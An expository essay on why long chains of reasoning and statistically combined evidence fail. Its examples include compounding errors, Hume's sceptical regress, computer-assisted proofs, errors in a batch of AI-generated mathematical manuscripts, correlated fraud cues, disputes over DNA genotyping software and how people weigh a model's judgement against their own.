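Mathematicians use chunking all the time. Once they have proved a lemma, a smaller result needed for a larger one, they can cite it in a single line and forget how the proof went. This shortens the chain they must hold in mind, but it also hides any mistake in the lemma. Chunking doesn't help with Halford's graphs, because a person who merges freshness and flavour into one variable can no longer see how each interacts with the icing.

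Writing relieves memory more directly. In a later rule, Descartes praised it for letting people leave nothing to memory and give their full attention to the ideas in front of them. He recommended very brief symbols so that the reader could still read through them all quickly.

The benefit of writing down intermediate results can be modest, at least on short problems. The pilot study *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?* used puzzles in which people must find the rules behind a grid of shapes. Participants found an average of 28.9 of the 42 rules when they could record partial solutions, and 26.2 when they could not. Each puzzle had only three rules, which may not have strained memory enough for notes to help much. Notes should help more with a 50-step proof, but the reader must still check that each step follows.

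Notes also let several people each check part of a long argument, but then none of them has followed all of it.

### How errors compound

Even with perfect notes, a long argument is fragile because every step carries some risk of error. If each of n steps is sound with probability r, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability that all of them are sound is

r × r × … × r = rⁿ

If a person gets each step of an argument right 95 percent of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 steps of a 20-step argument right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Almost two in three such arguments will therefore contain at least one error.

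Now suppose a checker finds and repairs 80 percent of the errors. The chance that a given step is wrong falls from 5 percent to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 percent, and the chance that the whole argument is sound rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

| Steps | All sound, unchecked | All sound after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

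For a 20-step argument to have a 95 percent chance of being sound, each step must be about 99.7 percent reliable, or roughly one error in 390 steps.

Suppose a checker reads a 20-step argument and reports no errors. Each step passes her check if it is sound (probability 0.95) or if it is wrong and she misses the error (0.01). If she never raises a false alarm, her report raises the probability that the whole argument is sound from 36 percent to (0.95 ÷ 0.96)²⁰, or 81 percent. About a fifth of the arguments she passes will still contain an error.

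These figures assume that every step is equally reliable, that every error is equally easy to find, and that the checker's repairs are always correct. If a second checker independently found 80 percent of the remaining errors, the figure would rise from 82 to 96 percent. But the errors the first checker missed are probably the subtle ones, so the second checker will tend to miss them too.

Whether errors are independent matters even more. One misunderstanding can spoil several steps at once, and when errors cluster in this way, more arguments contain no errors. If all 20 steps always failed together, 95 percent of arguments would be sound. If no two steps ever failed together, every argument would contain exactly one error, because 20 × 5 percent is 100 percent, and none would be sound. So when each step is 95 percent reliable, the whole argument could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent reliable.

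A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The applicant might leave the programme for reasons nobody on the committee considered. If half of flawed arguments had true conclusions, the conclusion of an unchecked 20-step argument would have a 68 percent chance of being true (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5).

Statistical combination is less fragile than a chain of inference because its result doesn't depend on a single sequence of steps. In an average of 20 standardised cues, misreading one cue by one standard deviation moves the average by 0.05. A false premise can change the conclusion of a chain far more, although it is easier to notice than a small error in a score.

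### Treating a probable step as certain

In everyday arguments, many steps are only probable. Psychologists call reasoning through such steps multistage or cascaded inference. The committee member's argument becomes an example if she admits that she isn't sure. Suppose that the applicant has a 70 percent chance of failing the methods course, that 80 percent of students who fail it leave, and that 10 percent of those who pass leave too. The probability that she will leave is

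0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

Someone who thinks "she will probably fail, and most students who fail leave" is likely to estimate an 80 percent chance that the student will leave. This person assumes the student will fail because failure is probable, and then ignores the chance that she will pass.

Charles Gettys, Clinton Kelly and Cameron Peterson (1973) tested for this mistake in *The Best Guess Hypothesis in Multistage Inference*. Their participants gave probabilities that were more extreme than the evidence justified. The answers were consistent with people taking the most likely result of the first stage and reasoning from it as if it were known. In simpler experiments from the same period, people who saw the evidence directly had usually made the opposite error, changing their estimates too little.

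David Schum, who studied how lawyers and intelligence analysts handle evidence, worked on cases where a person has only a report of an event. With Wesley DuCharme, he showed how the source's reliability changes the likelihood ratio. Let p be the probability of the event if the claim is true and q its probability if the claim is false. Let h be the probability that the source reports the event when it happened, and f the probability that the source reports it when it didn't. The likelihood ratio of the report is

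L = [h × p + f × (1 − p)] ÷ [h × q + f × (1 − q)]

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a suspect's car was near the scene if he is guilty, and a 10 percent chance if he is innocent. Seeing the car there is then 8 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the detective instead relies on a witness who reports seeing the car, and who is right nine times in ten whether or not it was there, this ratio falls to 4.1. If the detective hears the witness's report from a colleague who is equally error-prone, it falls to 2.8. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt is 89 percent if the detective sees the car, 80 percent with the witness's report and 74 percent with the colleague's account. Someone who treats each report as certainly true would say 89 percent in all three cases. In experiments by Schum and his colleagues, people often gave unreliable reports more weight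 than this calculation allows.

Best guessing may partly be a way to save memory. A person who keeps both possibilities open at each of five stages must track 32 combinations, while a best guesser tracks one. Best guessing does little harm when the early steps are nearly certain. If the applicant had a 95 percent chance of failing methods, the right answer would be 76.5 percent, close to the best guesser's 80. But over a long argument, the small doubts that a best guesser ignores compound. Writing out the probabilities corrects this, as long as someone can supply reasonable numbers.

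### Hume on checking one's own checking

A person who can make a mistake in an argument can also make one in checking it. David Hume built a sceptical argument from this in the first section of Part 4 of Book 1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that the rules of sciences like arithmetic are certain, but the people who apply them are fallible. A mathematician does not fully trust a proof when he first discovers it. He grows more confident each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his colleagues approve. Hume concluded that all knowledge reduces to probability. His argument up to this point agrees with the calculation above.

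Hume then argued that once a person has estimated how reliable her reasoning is, she has to ask how reliable that estimate is, and then ask the same about her answer. He thought that each new doubt reduces her original confidence and that, since the doubts never end, no confidence should remain. He did not expect anyone to give up their beliefs as a result, and he took this as evidence that belief comes from human nature more than from reasoning.

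The first doubt, about whether the proof is sound, lowers confidence in the theorem. Suppose 90 percent of a person's proofs are sound, and half of the theorems with flawed proofs are still true. The probability that a theorem is true is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 percent, whereas a reader who assumed the proof was sound would have said 100 percent.

The second doubt is about the 90 percent figure itself, which is only an estimate. Her true reliability might equally well be 85 or 95 percent. The theorem would then have a probability of 92.5 or 97.5 percent, and the average is still 95, so this doubt gives her no reason to be less sure of the theorem. Hume's argument requires every new doubt to lower the probability, but people can just as easily underestimate their own reliability as overestimate it.

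Hume was also mathematically wrong to claim that nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions. If a person multiplies her confidence by 0.9, then by 0.99, then by 0.999, and so on forever, it approaches about 89% of its starting value.

His worry is partly right about extreme conclusions. Suppose an argument gives a claim a probability of 99.9 percent, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the claim is as likely to be false as true. The probability becomes 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 99.4 percent, so the risk of being wrong is about six times what the argument implied. The same doubt would raise a probability of 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent. Doubt about an argument moves a person back towards what she would have believed without it, which may be higher or lower than the argument's result. So a reader should discount a long argument that ends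 in near-certainty, but one that ends in "probably" may need no discount.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that, unlike the one Hume's mathematician had, no one could go through in full. Their theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour.

In the proof, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. They also showed that each arrangement on the list is reducible, which means that if a map needing five colours contains it, a smaller map needs five colours too. The first map therefore could not have been the smallest. Checking reducibility took more than a thousand hours of computer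 time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem as a proof changes what the word means. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can look it over and verify it. Appel and Haken's readers could not do this for one important step and had only a report that a machine had completed it. Tymoczko compared them to Martian mathematicians who begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof because Simon, a genius in their community, gets such dependable results. He concluded that belief in the theorem rests partly on an experiment, running a program on a physical machine, and so is closer to belief in a result from the natural sciences.

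Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, but is not part of what makes it one. On this view, computers give mathematicians another way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, and so on the reliability of whoever did them. Other critics might add the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of pages written by about a hundred mathematicians.

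Descartes's account of memory supports Tymoczko's critics, because even a reader of a two-page proof trusts that she checked page one correctly. Tymoczko seems to have been wrong to distinguish sharply between proofs checked by people and proofs checked by machines, at least on whether to believe the theorem. His objection is stronger when someone wants to know why the theorem is true, since a report that the machine found every arrangement reducible explains very little.

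People also worried that the program might contain a bug. Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, removed most of this worry in 2005 by having a proof assistant called Coq check the whole theorem. In a proof assistant, people write every definition and step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Appel and Haken's program did one specialised job, but the kernel has checked thousands of unrelated proofs, so people have had many chances to notice a fault in it. The risk of error still compounds with each step, but the risk per step is now so small that even millions of steps cause no concern.

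A person still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. If Gonthier had defined "map" in a way that left out some maps, the kernel would have certified a proof of a weaker theorem. Reading a statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading the proof, and people can do it with ordinary care.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They cover 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

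Some of the October manuscripts came with formal versions in Lean, a proof assistant. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that these covered about 42 percent of the main results. Mathematicians who wanted to check the rest had to read the proofs. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

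A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two had taken from it. The assumption of independent errors does not account for this kind of failure. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

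Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is a rate of 0.4 percent, but the true error rate may be higher, because outside mathematicians have had time to study few of the manuscripts closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He found seven relevant, only one of which had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

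Readers have also had trouble understanding the manuscripts. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean version of that paper would let him check whether the result was correct, but it probably wouldn't help him understand it.

Formal checking has already run into problems with the translation between written proofs and code. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a written paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the two do not correspond, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code describes a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different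 proofs. If so, the theorem is probably correct, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why it is true are following an argument that Lean did not check.

OpenAI has also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long and unpublished. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. If each page independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being free of errors, the whole proof would have about a 32 percent chance of being free of errors.

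## Whether people can audit evidence that has been added up statistically

A reader checking a long proof can stop at the first wrong step, because everything that depends on it is in doubt. A statistical judgement has no steps, so people usually check one by asking whether each cue deserves its weight. Every cue can pass this check even when the final probability is eight times too high.

### Ten cues that each pass

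Suppose an insurer receives one fraudulent claim for every 100 honest ones. Its model uses ten cues, such as a new address or a new phone number. Each cue appears in 16 percent of fraudulent claims and 10 percent of honest ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. One claim shows all ten. If the cues are independent among fraudulent claims and also among honest ones, the odds of fraud are

1/100 × 1.6¹⁰ = 1.10

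which is a probability of about 52 percent.

Now suppose that seven of the cues come from a single fact, which is that the claimant has just moved house. People who move get a new address, a new phone number, a new bank branch and so on, and in this example the seven cues always appear together or not at all. Together they are worth one cue. With the other three, the insurer has four cues' worth of evidence, and the odds are

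1/100 × 1.6⁴ = 0.066

or about 6 percent.

An auditor who checks each cue separately in old files will find it in 16 percent of fraudulent claims and 10 percent of honest ones, whether the cues are independent or share a cause. To tell these two cases apart, she has to check how often the cues occur together. Among honest claims, a new address and a new phone number should appear together in 1 percent of files if they are independent (10 percent of 10 percent), but in 10 percent if both come from a move. Ten cues make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and she has to check each pair among both the fraudulent and the honest claims.

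Checking cues in pairs may not be enough either. If two cues are the results of two fair coin tosses and a third is whether they match, any two of the cues are independent, but together they determine the third.

She also misses small errors in the ratios. Ten independent cues would give a 22 percent probability of fraud if the true ratio of each were 1.4, and 78 percent if it were 1.8. To distinguish 1.4 from 1.6, she has to tell whether a cue appears in 14 or 16 percent of fraudulent claims. She would need about 1,300 known frauds for that difference to be twice its standard error.

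Fitting a model's weights together, as in regression, allows for some of the overlap, because a cue that repeats others adds little to the prediction. But the fitted weights can mislead the auditor in the other direction. If the model spreads the evidence of the move evenly over the seven cues, each multiplies the odds by only 1.07. If she checks the files and finds that a new phone number is 1.6 times as common in fraudulent claims as in legitimate ones, she could wrongly conclude that the model gives it too little weight.

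### Adding up evidence in one's head

The auditor might instead look at all the evidence and judge whether the total seems right. The American psychologist Ward Edwards spent much of the 1960s studying how well people do this. In a typical experiment, one bag holds 70 red chips and 30 blue ones, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The probability that the experimenter picked the mostly red bag is therefore 97 percent, but people usually say 70 or 80.

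In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, Edwards reported that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the correct calculation, but by too little. He called this conservatism, and estimated that it takes two to five observations to move people as far as one observation should.

Someone who discounted the insurer's ten cues at that rate would treat them as two to five cues and estimate a probability of 2.5 to 9.5 percent. That is far too low if the cues are independent, but about right if seven of them come from a house move. In the second case she would be right by luck, because she would discount independent cues just as heavily. Her discount might also be smaller for cues this weak. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that conservatism stayed constant as the amount of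 data grew but decreased when each piece of data was less informative.

Edwards thought that people judge single pieces of evidence fairly well but go wrong when they combine them. Other psychologists suspected that people simply avoid giving extreme answers. In the probabilistic information processing system (PIP) that Edwards proposed, a person estimates the likelihood ratio for each new report, and a computer multiplies the ratios together.

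*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes a large test of the idea, funded by the United States Air Force. Participants read reports about a simulated military situation and judged the odds of several kinds of war against peace. PIP was at least twice as efficient as the best of three rival systems, and four or five times as efficient as one that resembled the practice of the time (the abstract and introduction give different figures). The simulation had no objectively correct odds, so this result can't show that PIP's conclusions were right. In a smaller experiment that did have correct answers, PIP was far better than asking people for the overall odds and came close to the best possible performance, though its answers were sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

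In another experiment, Edwards tested whether the people who estimate the ratios should see the computer's running total. The results supported his suspicion that they should not. Someone who knows that the odds already favour war may read the next report as a sign of war too, and the computer would then count the earlier reports twice.

PIP would still give the insurer 52 percent in both cases. A person who sees only "new phone number" has no reason to give it a ratio other than 1.6. The insurer could instead ask how much a new phone number adds when the file also shows a new address, and the right ratio would be close to 1. But by the tenth cue the person would have to consider nine others at once, and the academics in Halford's experiment were guessing when they had to relate just five variables.

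People may not agree on the single judgements either. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people to rate how likely a statement was, given one premise. For example, if there was an accident on the highway, how likely is it that traffic was worse than usual? Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 such inferences. When a new group rated 30 of them, its average ratings correlated .98 with the original averages. But individuals disagreed most about inferences of middling strength, and they never closely agreed that an inference was moderately likely.

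These ratings were of probabilities rather than likelihood ratios, and nobody had to combine premises. Still, the results suggest that PIP should average many people's estimates, since likelihood ratios of 1.4 from one person and 1.8 from another lead to very different totals over ten cues. Replacing the people with language models might not help, because the eight models that Kamath and colleagues tested, all from 2025, rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale.

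### Missing the overlap

People who update their beliefs conservatively give evidence too little weight, but people can also give it too much when pieces of evidence overlap, even if they know exactly how they overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75.

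Half the participants saw those four numbers. The others saw the first computer's estimate, 12, and then its average with each of the other three estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. The two sets contain the same information, because anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number can work out that the other number is 9. But someone who averages 12, 10.5, 11 and 6 gets 9.88, which gives the first computer's estimate extra weight because it is included in all four numbers.

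Enke and Zimmermann measured this mistake with a number χ that runs from 0 (the person removes all of the overlap) to 1 (she ignores it). Her estimate is then

correct average + ⅜ × χ × (first estimate − average of the other three)

In this round, ignoring the overlap entirely (full neglect) would put an estimate ⅜ × (12 − 6.33) = 2.1 above the correct answer. The median estimate was 9.1 among people who saw the overlapping numbers and 8 among those who saw the original ones. The two groups' estimates differed significantly in nine of ten rounds, always in the direction expected from neglect.

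Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's study could not start until they had answered questions about how the numbers arose, including some that required them to calculate the averages themselves. Most participants then either corrected for nearly all of the overlap in the evidence or ignored it almost completely. Tripling the payment made people take longer but did not reduce this error. The study's online appendix gives a median χ, which measures how far people neglected the overlap, of 0.68 for the basic task.

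The mistake almost disappeared when participants had only two computers and two numbers to consider, with a median χ of 0. The median rose to 0.25 when they saw more numbers derived from two computers, although the arithmetic was no harder. The vast majority answered correctly when they worked with both the original and the overlapping versions, which suggests that people could do the arithmetic but many had not noticed that they needed to.

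This suggests that a diagram of which cues share a source would help auditors of small models more than a list of cues and weights. The result is less encouraging for large models, because Enke and Zimmermann's participants had complete instructions on how four numbers overlapped, while an auditor of a model with hundreds of cues usually has to discover the overlap herself.

Experience may not teach her to account for the overlap. In the round above, the true number of items was 10, so the people who ignored the overlap came closer than those who reasoned correctly. Ignoring overlap makes estimates too extreme, but the errors go in both directions and average out to zero, so someone who looks only at her average error won't notice them.

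### How a sum fails and how a chain fails

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasts two styles of reasoning in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a post about how GiveWell compares causes. Sequence thinking has the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X", with a best guess for each part. Cluster thinking means considering a decision from several perspectives, some of them crude, and weighing the conclusions they lead to.

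Karnofsky thinks that clusters lead to better decisions because one bad guess can ruin a sequence. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death. It relies on ten propositions, which Hanson thinks are each 50 to 80 percent probable. At 70 percent each, the chance that all ten hold is about 3 percent. If the correct probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000, the chance would fall to 1 in 2.5 million.

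A mistake like this may do little damage to a sum of evidence if no cue has much weight. If the auditor entirely discredits one of the insurer's ten independent cues, the probability of fraud falls from 52 to 41 percent. But adding up evidence does not limit the weight of any one cue. If an eleventh cue had a ratio of 10,000, the other ten would hardly matter. Cluster thinking is more cautious here than multiplying ratios. If one uncertain argument concluded that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, and another concluded that it is ten times as promising, Karnofsky would give the first no more weight than the second.

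He also thinks that sequences are better for discussion, because their assumptions are visible, and that the world needs more of them. Someone who has weighed many perspectives can't list them all with their weights, so when asked to explain her judgement she may give only one unconvincing reason. A critic who refutes that reason has removed only a little of the support for her judgement, though both of them may think he has won the argument.

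Jonah Sinick, who had worked at GiveWell, makes a related case in *Many weak arguments vs one relatively strong* (2013). He gives six weak arguments that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings, including that graduates in these subjects earn more, that many well-paid jobs need quantitative skills, and that conventional wisdom favours these subjects. He also gives objections to each argument. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all six fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. Sinick is only about 90 percent confident in the conclusion, because some of the objections overlap.

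In a comment under the post, he says that such reasoning usually goes wrong because a single selection effect has shaped all the evidence. He imagines an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, her colleagues favour the sector, impressive people are joining it, and the project seems good to her. A bubble could cause all four.

A shared cause like this can make it much more likely that all the arguments fail together, without making any one of them look weaker. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of something that would defeat all six of Sinick's arguments at once, and that otherwise each fails independently with a probability of 37.5 percent. Each argument still has a 50 percent chance of failing overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375), but the chance that all six fail is about 20 percent, 13 times as high as it would be if their failures were independent.

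Clustered errors leave more chains of reasoning completely sound, but they make sums of evidence less reliable. A sum's conclusion holds unless many cues fail, and clustering makes it more likely that many will fail together. Weak arguments are particularly prone to clustering because people can find some for almost any position. A person whose friends all hold one view will hear dozens of weak arguments for it, and may take their number as a sign of their strength.

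### How DNA software combines evidence

Criminal courts regularly rely on evidence that software has added up in this way. To compare DNA, laboratories examine about 20 places on the genome, called loci, where people differ in how many times a short sequence repeats. A person inherits one version, or allele, from each parent. Someone with 13 repeats from one parent and 14 from the other at a locus has the genotype 13/14 there. An instrument charts a peak for each allele it detects, and a higher peak means more DNA.

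Analysts can usually read a good DNA sample from one person by eye. But a bag that several people have touched may carry DNA from all of them, with some real peaks too small to see and some visible peaks that are noise. *First impressions matter*, a study of forensic practice, describes how such mixtures turned what had been simple multiplication into "a statistical nightmare". Laboratories now use probabilistic genotyping software, which tries many combinations of genotypes for the contributors and calculates how well each would explain the pattern of peaks.

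Suppose the program assigns a 60 percent chance that one contributor is 13/14 at a locus, and 5 percent of the population is 13/14. If the defendant is 13/14, the likelihood ratio at that locus is 0.6 ÷ 0.05, or 12, which supports his having contributed. If the program had given 13/14 only a 1 percent chance, the ratio would be 0.2, which counts against it. The program then combines the loci, roughly by multiplying their ratios, so a ratio of 2 at each of 21 loci gives a combined ratio of about 2 million.

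Multiplying is easier to justify here than it was for the insurer, because people inherit most of these loci nearly independently. But the calculations for all the loci share some assumptions, such as how many people contributed to the sample and how high a peak must be to count. A mistake in one of these assumptions can distort the results at many loci, as the house move distorted seven cues. *When algorithms testify* notes that a forensic analyst still oversees the important decisions.

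### One plastic bag and two programs

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal drug case in which the two best-known genotyping programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same sample from a plastic bag. Both favoured the view that the defendant had not contributed DNA to the sample. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 for that view, and TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. If other evidence had made it 90 percent likely that the defendant's DNA was on the bag, STRmix's ratio would have reduced that probability to 27 percent, and TrueAllele's to less than 1 in 100,000.

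Thompson compared the results locus by locus and traced the gap between them to several small differences in settings and methods. One difference was in the threshold below which the analyst ignores a peak. He concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

People connected with both programs replied that most of the gap came from differences in the data the programs had used. Mark Perlin, whose company Cybergenetics makes TrueAllele, wrote in *Commentary on: Thompson WC* (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024) that TrueAllele had used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023) made the same point on behalf of STRmix in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*. Both teams ran STRmix again with different settings.

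| Program and source of the result | Threshold (rfu) | Contributors assumed | Ratio against the defendant's having contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, as reported in the case | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 2 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 2 | 125,000 |
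| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The replies explain why the programs disagreed, but they also support Thompson's broader point. One program gave ratios between 3 and 30 million for a single sample, depending on choices a juror would never hear about. Adding a third contributor at 25 rfu reduced the ratio from 125,000 to 20.

Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person and considered two much more probable. One way to allow for the doubt is to average the two results, weighted by how probable each number of contributors is. But even a 1 percent chance of a third contributor would bring the combined ratio down to about 2,000, much closer to 20 than to 125,000. The method built into STRmix gave about 17,000.

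Thompson recommends that analysts repeat their calculations with different thresholds and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues object that this would leave the analyst with a dozen numbers and no way to tell which is right, and tempt her to pick the one she likes. They borrow an analogy from Charles Berger about two weather forecasters. People who hear them disagree learn only that forecasts can differ. They would know whom to believe if they learned that one had been right on 90 percent of the past 1,000 days and the other on 50 percent.

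Repeated runs of the analysis can't identify the correct likelihood ratio. Only tests on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known can do that, and Thompson accepts that such tests are necessary. But repeated runs with different thresholds can show a court that a ratio is unstable, which is useful even when nobody knows the correct value. An analyst could avoid the temptation to report only favourable results by choosing the thresholds in advance and reporting every result.

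Researchers have run many tests on known mixtures. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that 31 laboratories used STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and got consistent results, and that STRmix and an open-source program, EuroForMix, generally gave ratios within a factor of ten of each other. However, *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* includes mixtures on which the two programs differed more than a thousandfold. Kalafut and colleagues point out that the researchers in that study acknowledge misusing EuroForMix. A review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted in *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (2023), found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable such software is.

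### Reading the source code

Defence lawyers have often asked for the program's source code instead. In *New Jersey v. Pickett*, a murder case, the prosecution relied on TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from a gun and a ski mask. Cybergenetics treated the code as a trade secret and would let the defence inspect it only under strict conditions. Perlin said the code had about 170,000 lines and would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. In February 2021, an appeals court ordered the state to give the defence's experts access to the code under a protective order.

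*Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) argues that reading code without extensive testing is a poor way to find errors. Independent code review had found none of the coding errors that the paper examined. However, outsiders have had few chances to read the code, which weakens this evidence. A defence expert who read the code of a program developed by New York City's laboratory found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data from the calculation.

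Access to the code can reveal a mistake or a hidden rule of this kind, but it would not have settled the dispute over the plastic bag, where neither side blamed a bug. The useful evidence there came from rerunning STRmix with different settings. A defence team in a similar case would probably learn more from a working copy of the program and permission to test it on known mixtures than from the code alone.

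### What jurors make of the ratio

A juror who hears that the DNA evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed than if he did not may think the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he did. That would be correct only if the odds were even beforehand. If 10,000 other people were equally likely to have left the DNA, the odds start at 1 to 10,000, and a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. Jurors may also make the opposite mistake of dismissing the evidence because other people would match too, although it has made the defendant about a thousand times more likely to be the source.

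William Thompson and Eryn Newman studied this in 2015 with 541 people recruited online. Participants read about a DNA or shoeprint comparison, and an expert described its strength as a likelihood ratio, in words, or as the probability that a random person would match. Both mistakes were common. Participants' verdicts still depended on the strength of the DNA evidence however the expert described it, but they depended on the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave the probability of a random match.

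In two experiments that Kristy Martire and colleagues published in 2013, people read about a theft trial and changed their minds much less than the likelihood ratio justified, as Edwards would have expected. But when an expert's evidence weakly supported guilt, people tended to become less sure that the defendant was guilty, especially if the expert described the strength of the evidence in words. Jurors who reacted this way to ten weak pieces of evidence of guilt would move further from the conclusion the evidence supports with each one.

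Giving a huge ratio less weight than the arithmetic suggests can be reasonable. If a laboratory mixes up samples and wrongly implicates someone once in 1,000 cases, a reported ratio of 1.2 million is only about as strong as a ratio of 1,000. The weight that Thompson and Newman's participants gave to DNA fitted a calculation that included their own estimates of the risk of coincidence, laboratory error and a frame-up. A juror who treats a ratio of 10 million much like one of 10,000 may understand the evidence better than an expert who reports only the software's result.

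## When people accept or reject a model's judgement

Jurors almost never find out whether the DNA software was right, but people who use a forecasting model at work often learn how accurate it was. Admissions officers, for example, see how well the applicants they admit do. They can then compare the model's mistakes with their own, and experiments suggest that people forgive their own mistakes more readily, even when those mistakes are larger.

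### Betting on the model or on oneself

Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people at a university laboratory to play an admissions officer for a business school. They had to predict past students' percentile rank among their classmates on a measure that combined grades, the respect of other students and success at work. Each student's file included test scores, interview quality and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

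The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made predictions for 15 students and learned how each student had done. A second saw the model's predictions for 15 students, along with the true results. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten new students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

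People in every group would have earned more by choosing the model, with an average of $1.78 against $1.38 for their own predictions. Most of the control group chose the model, but most people who had seen both sets of predictions chose their own. The test statistic that Dietvorst and colleagues report implies that the share choosing the model was about 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both than among people who had not seen the model's predictions. Of the 90 people who saw both, 61 had watched the model do better than they did, and even among them the share was more than 30 points lower. People who saw only the model's predictions were also less likely to choose it. Seeing only their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions.

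After the ten paid predictions, people rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles.

| What people had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves | Model within 5 percentiles (estimate) | Themselves within 5 percentiles (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Own predictions | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
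| Model's predictions | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |
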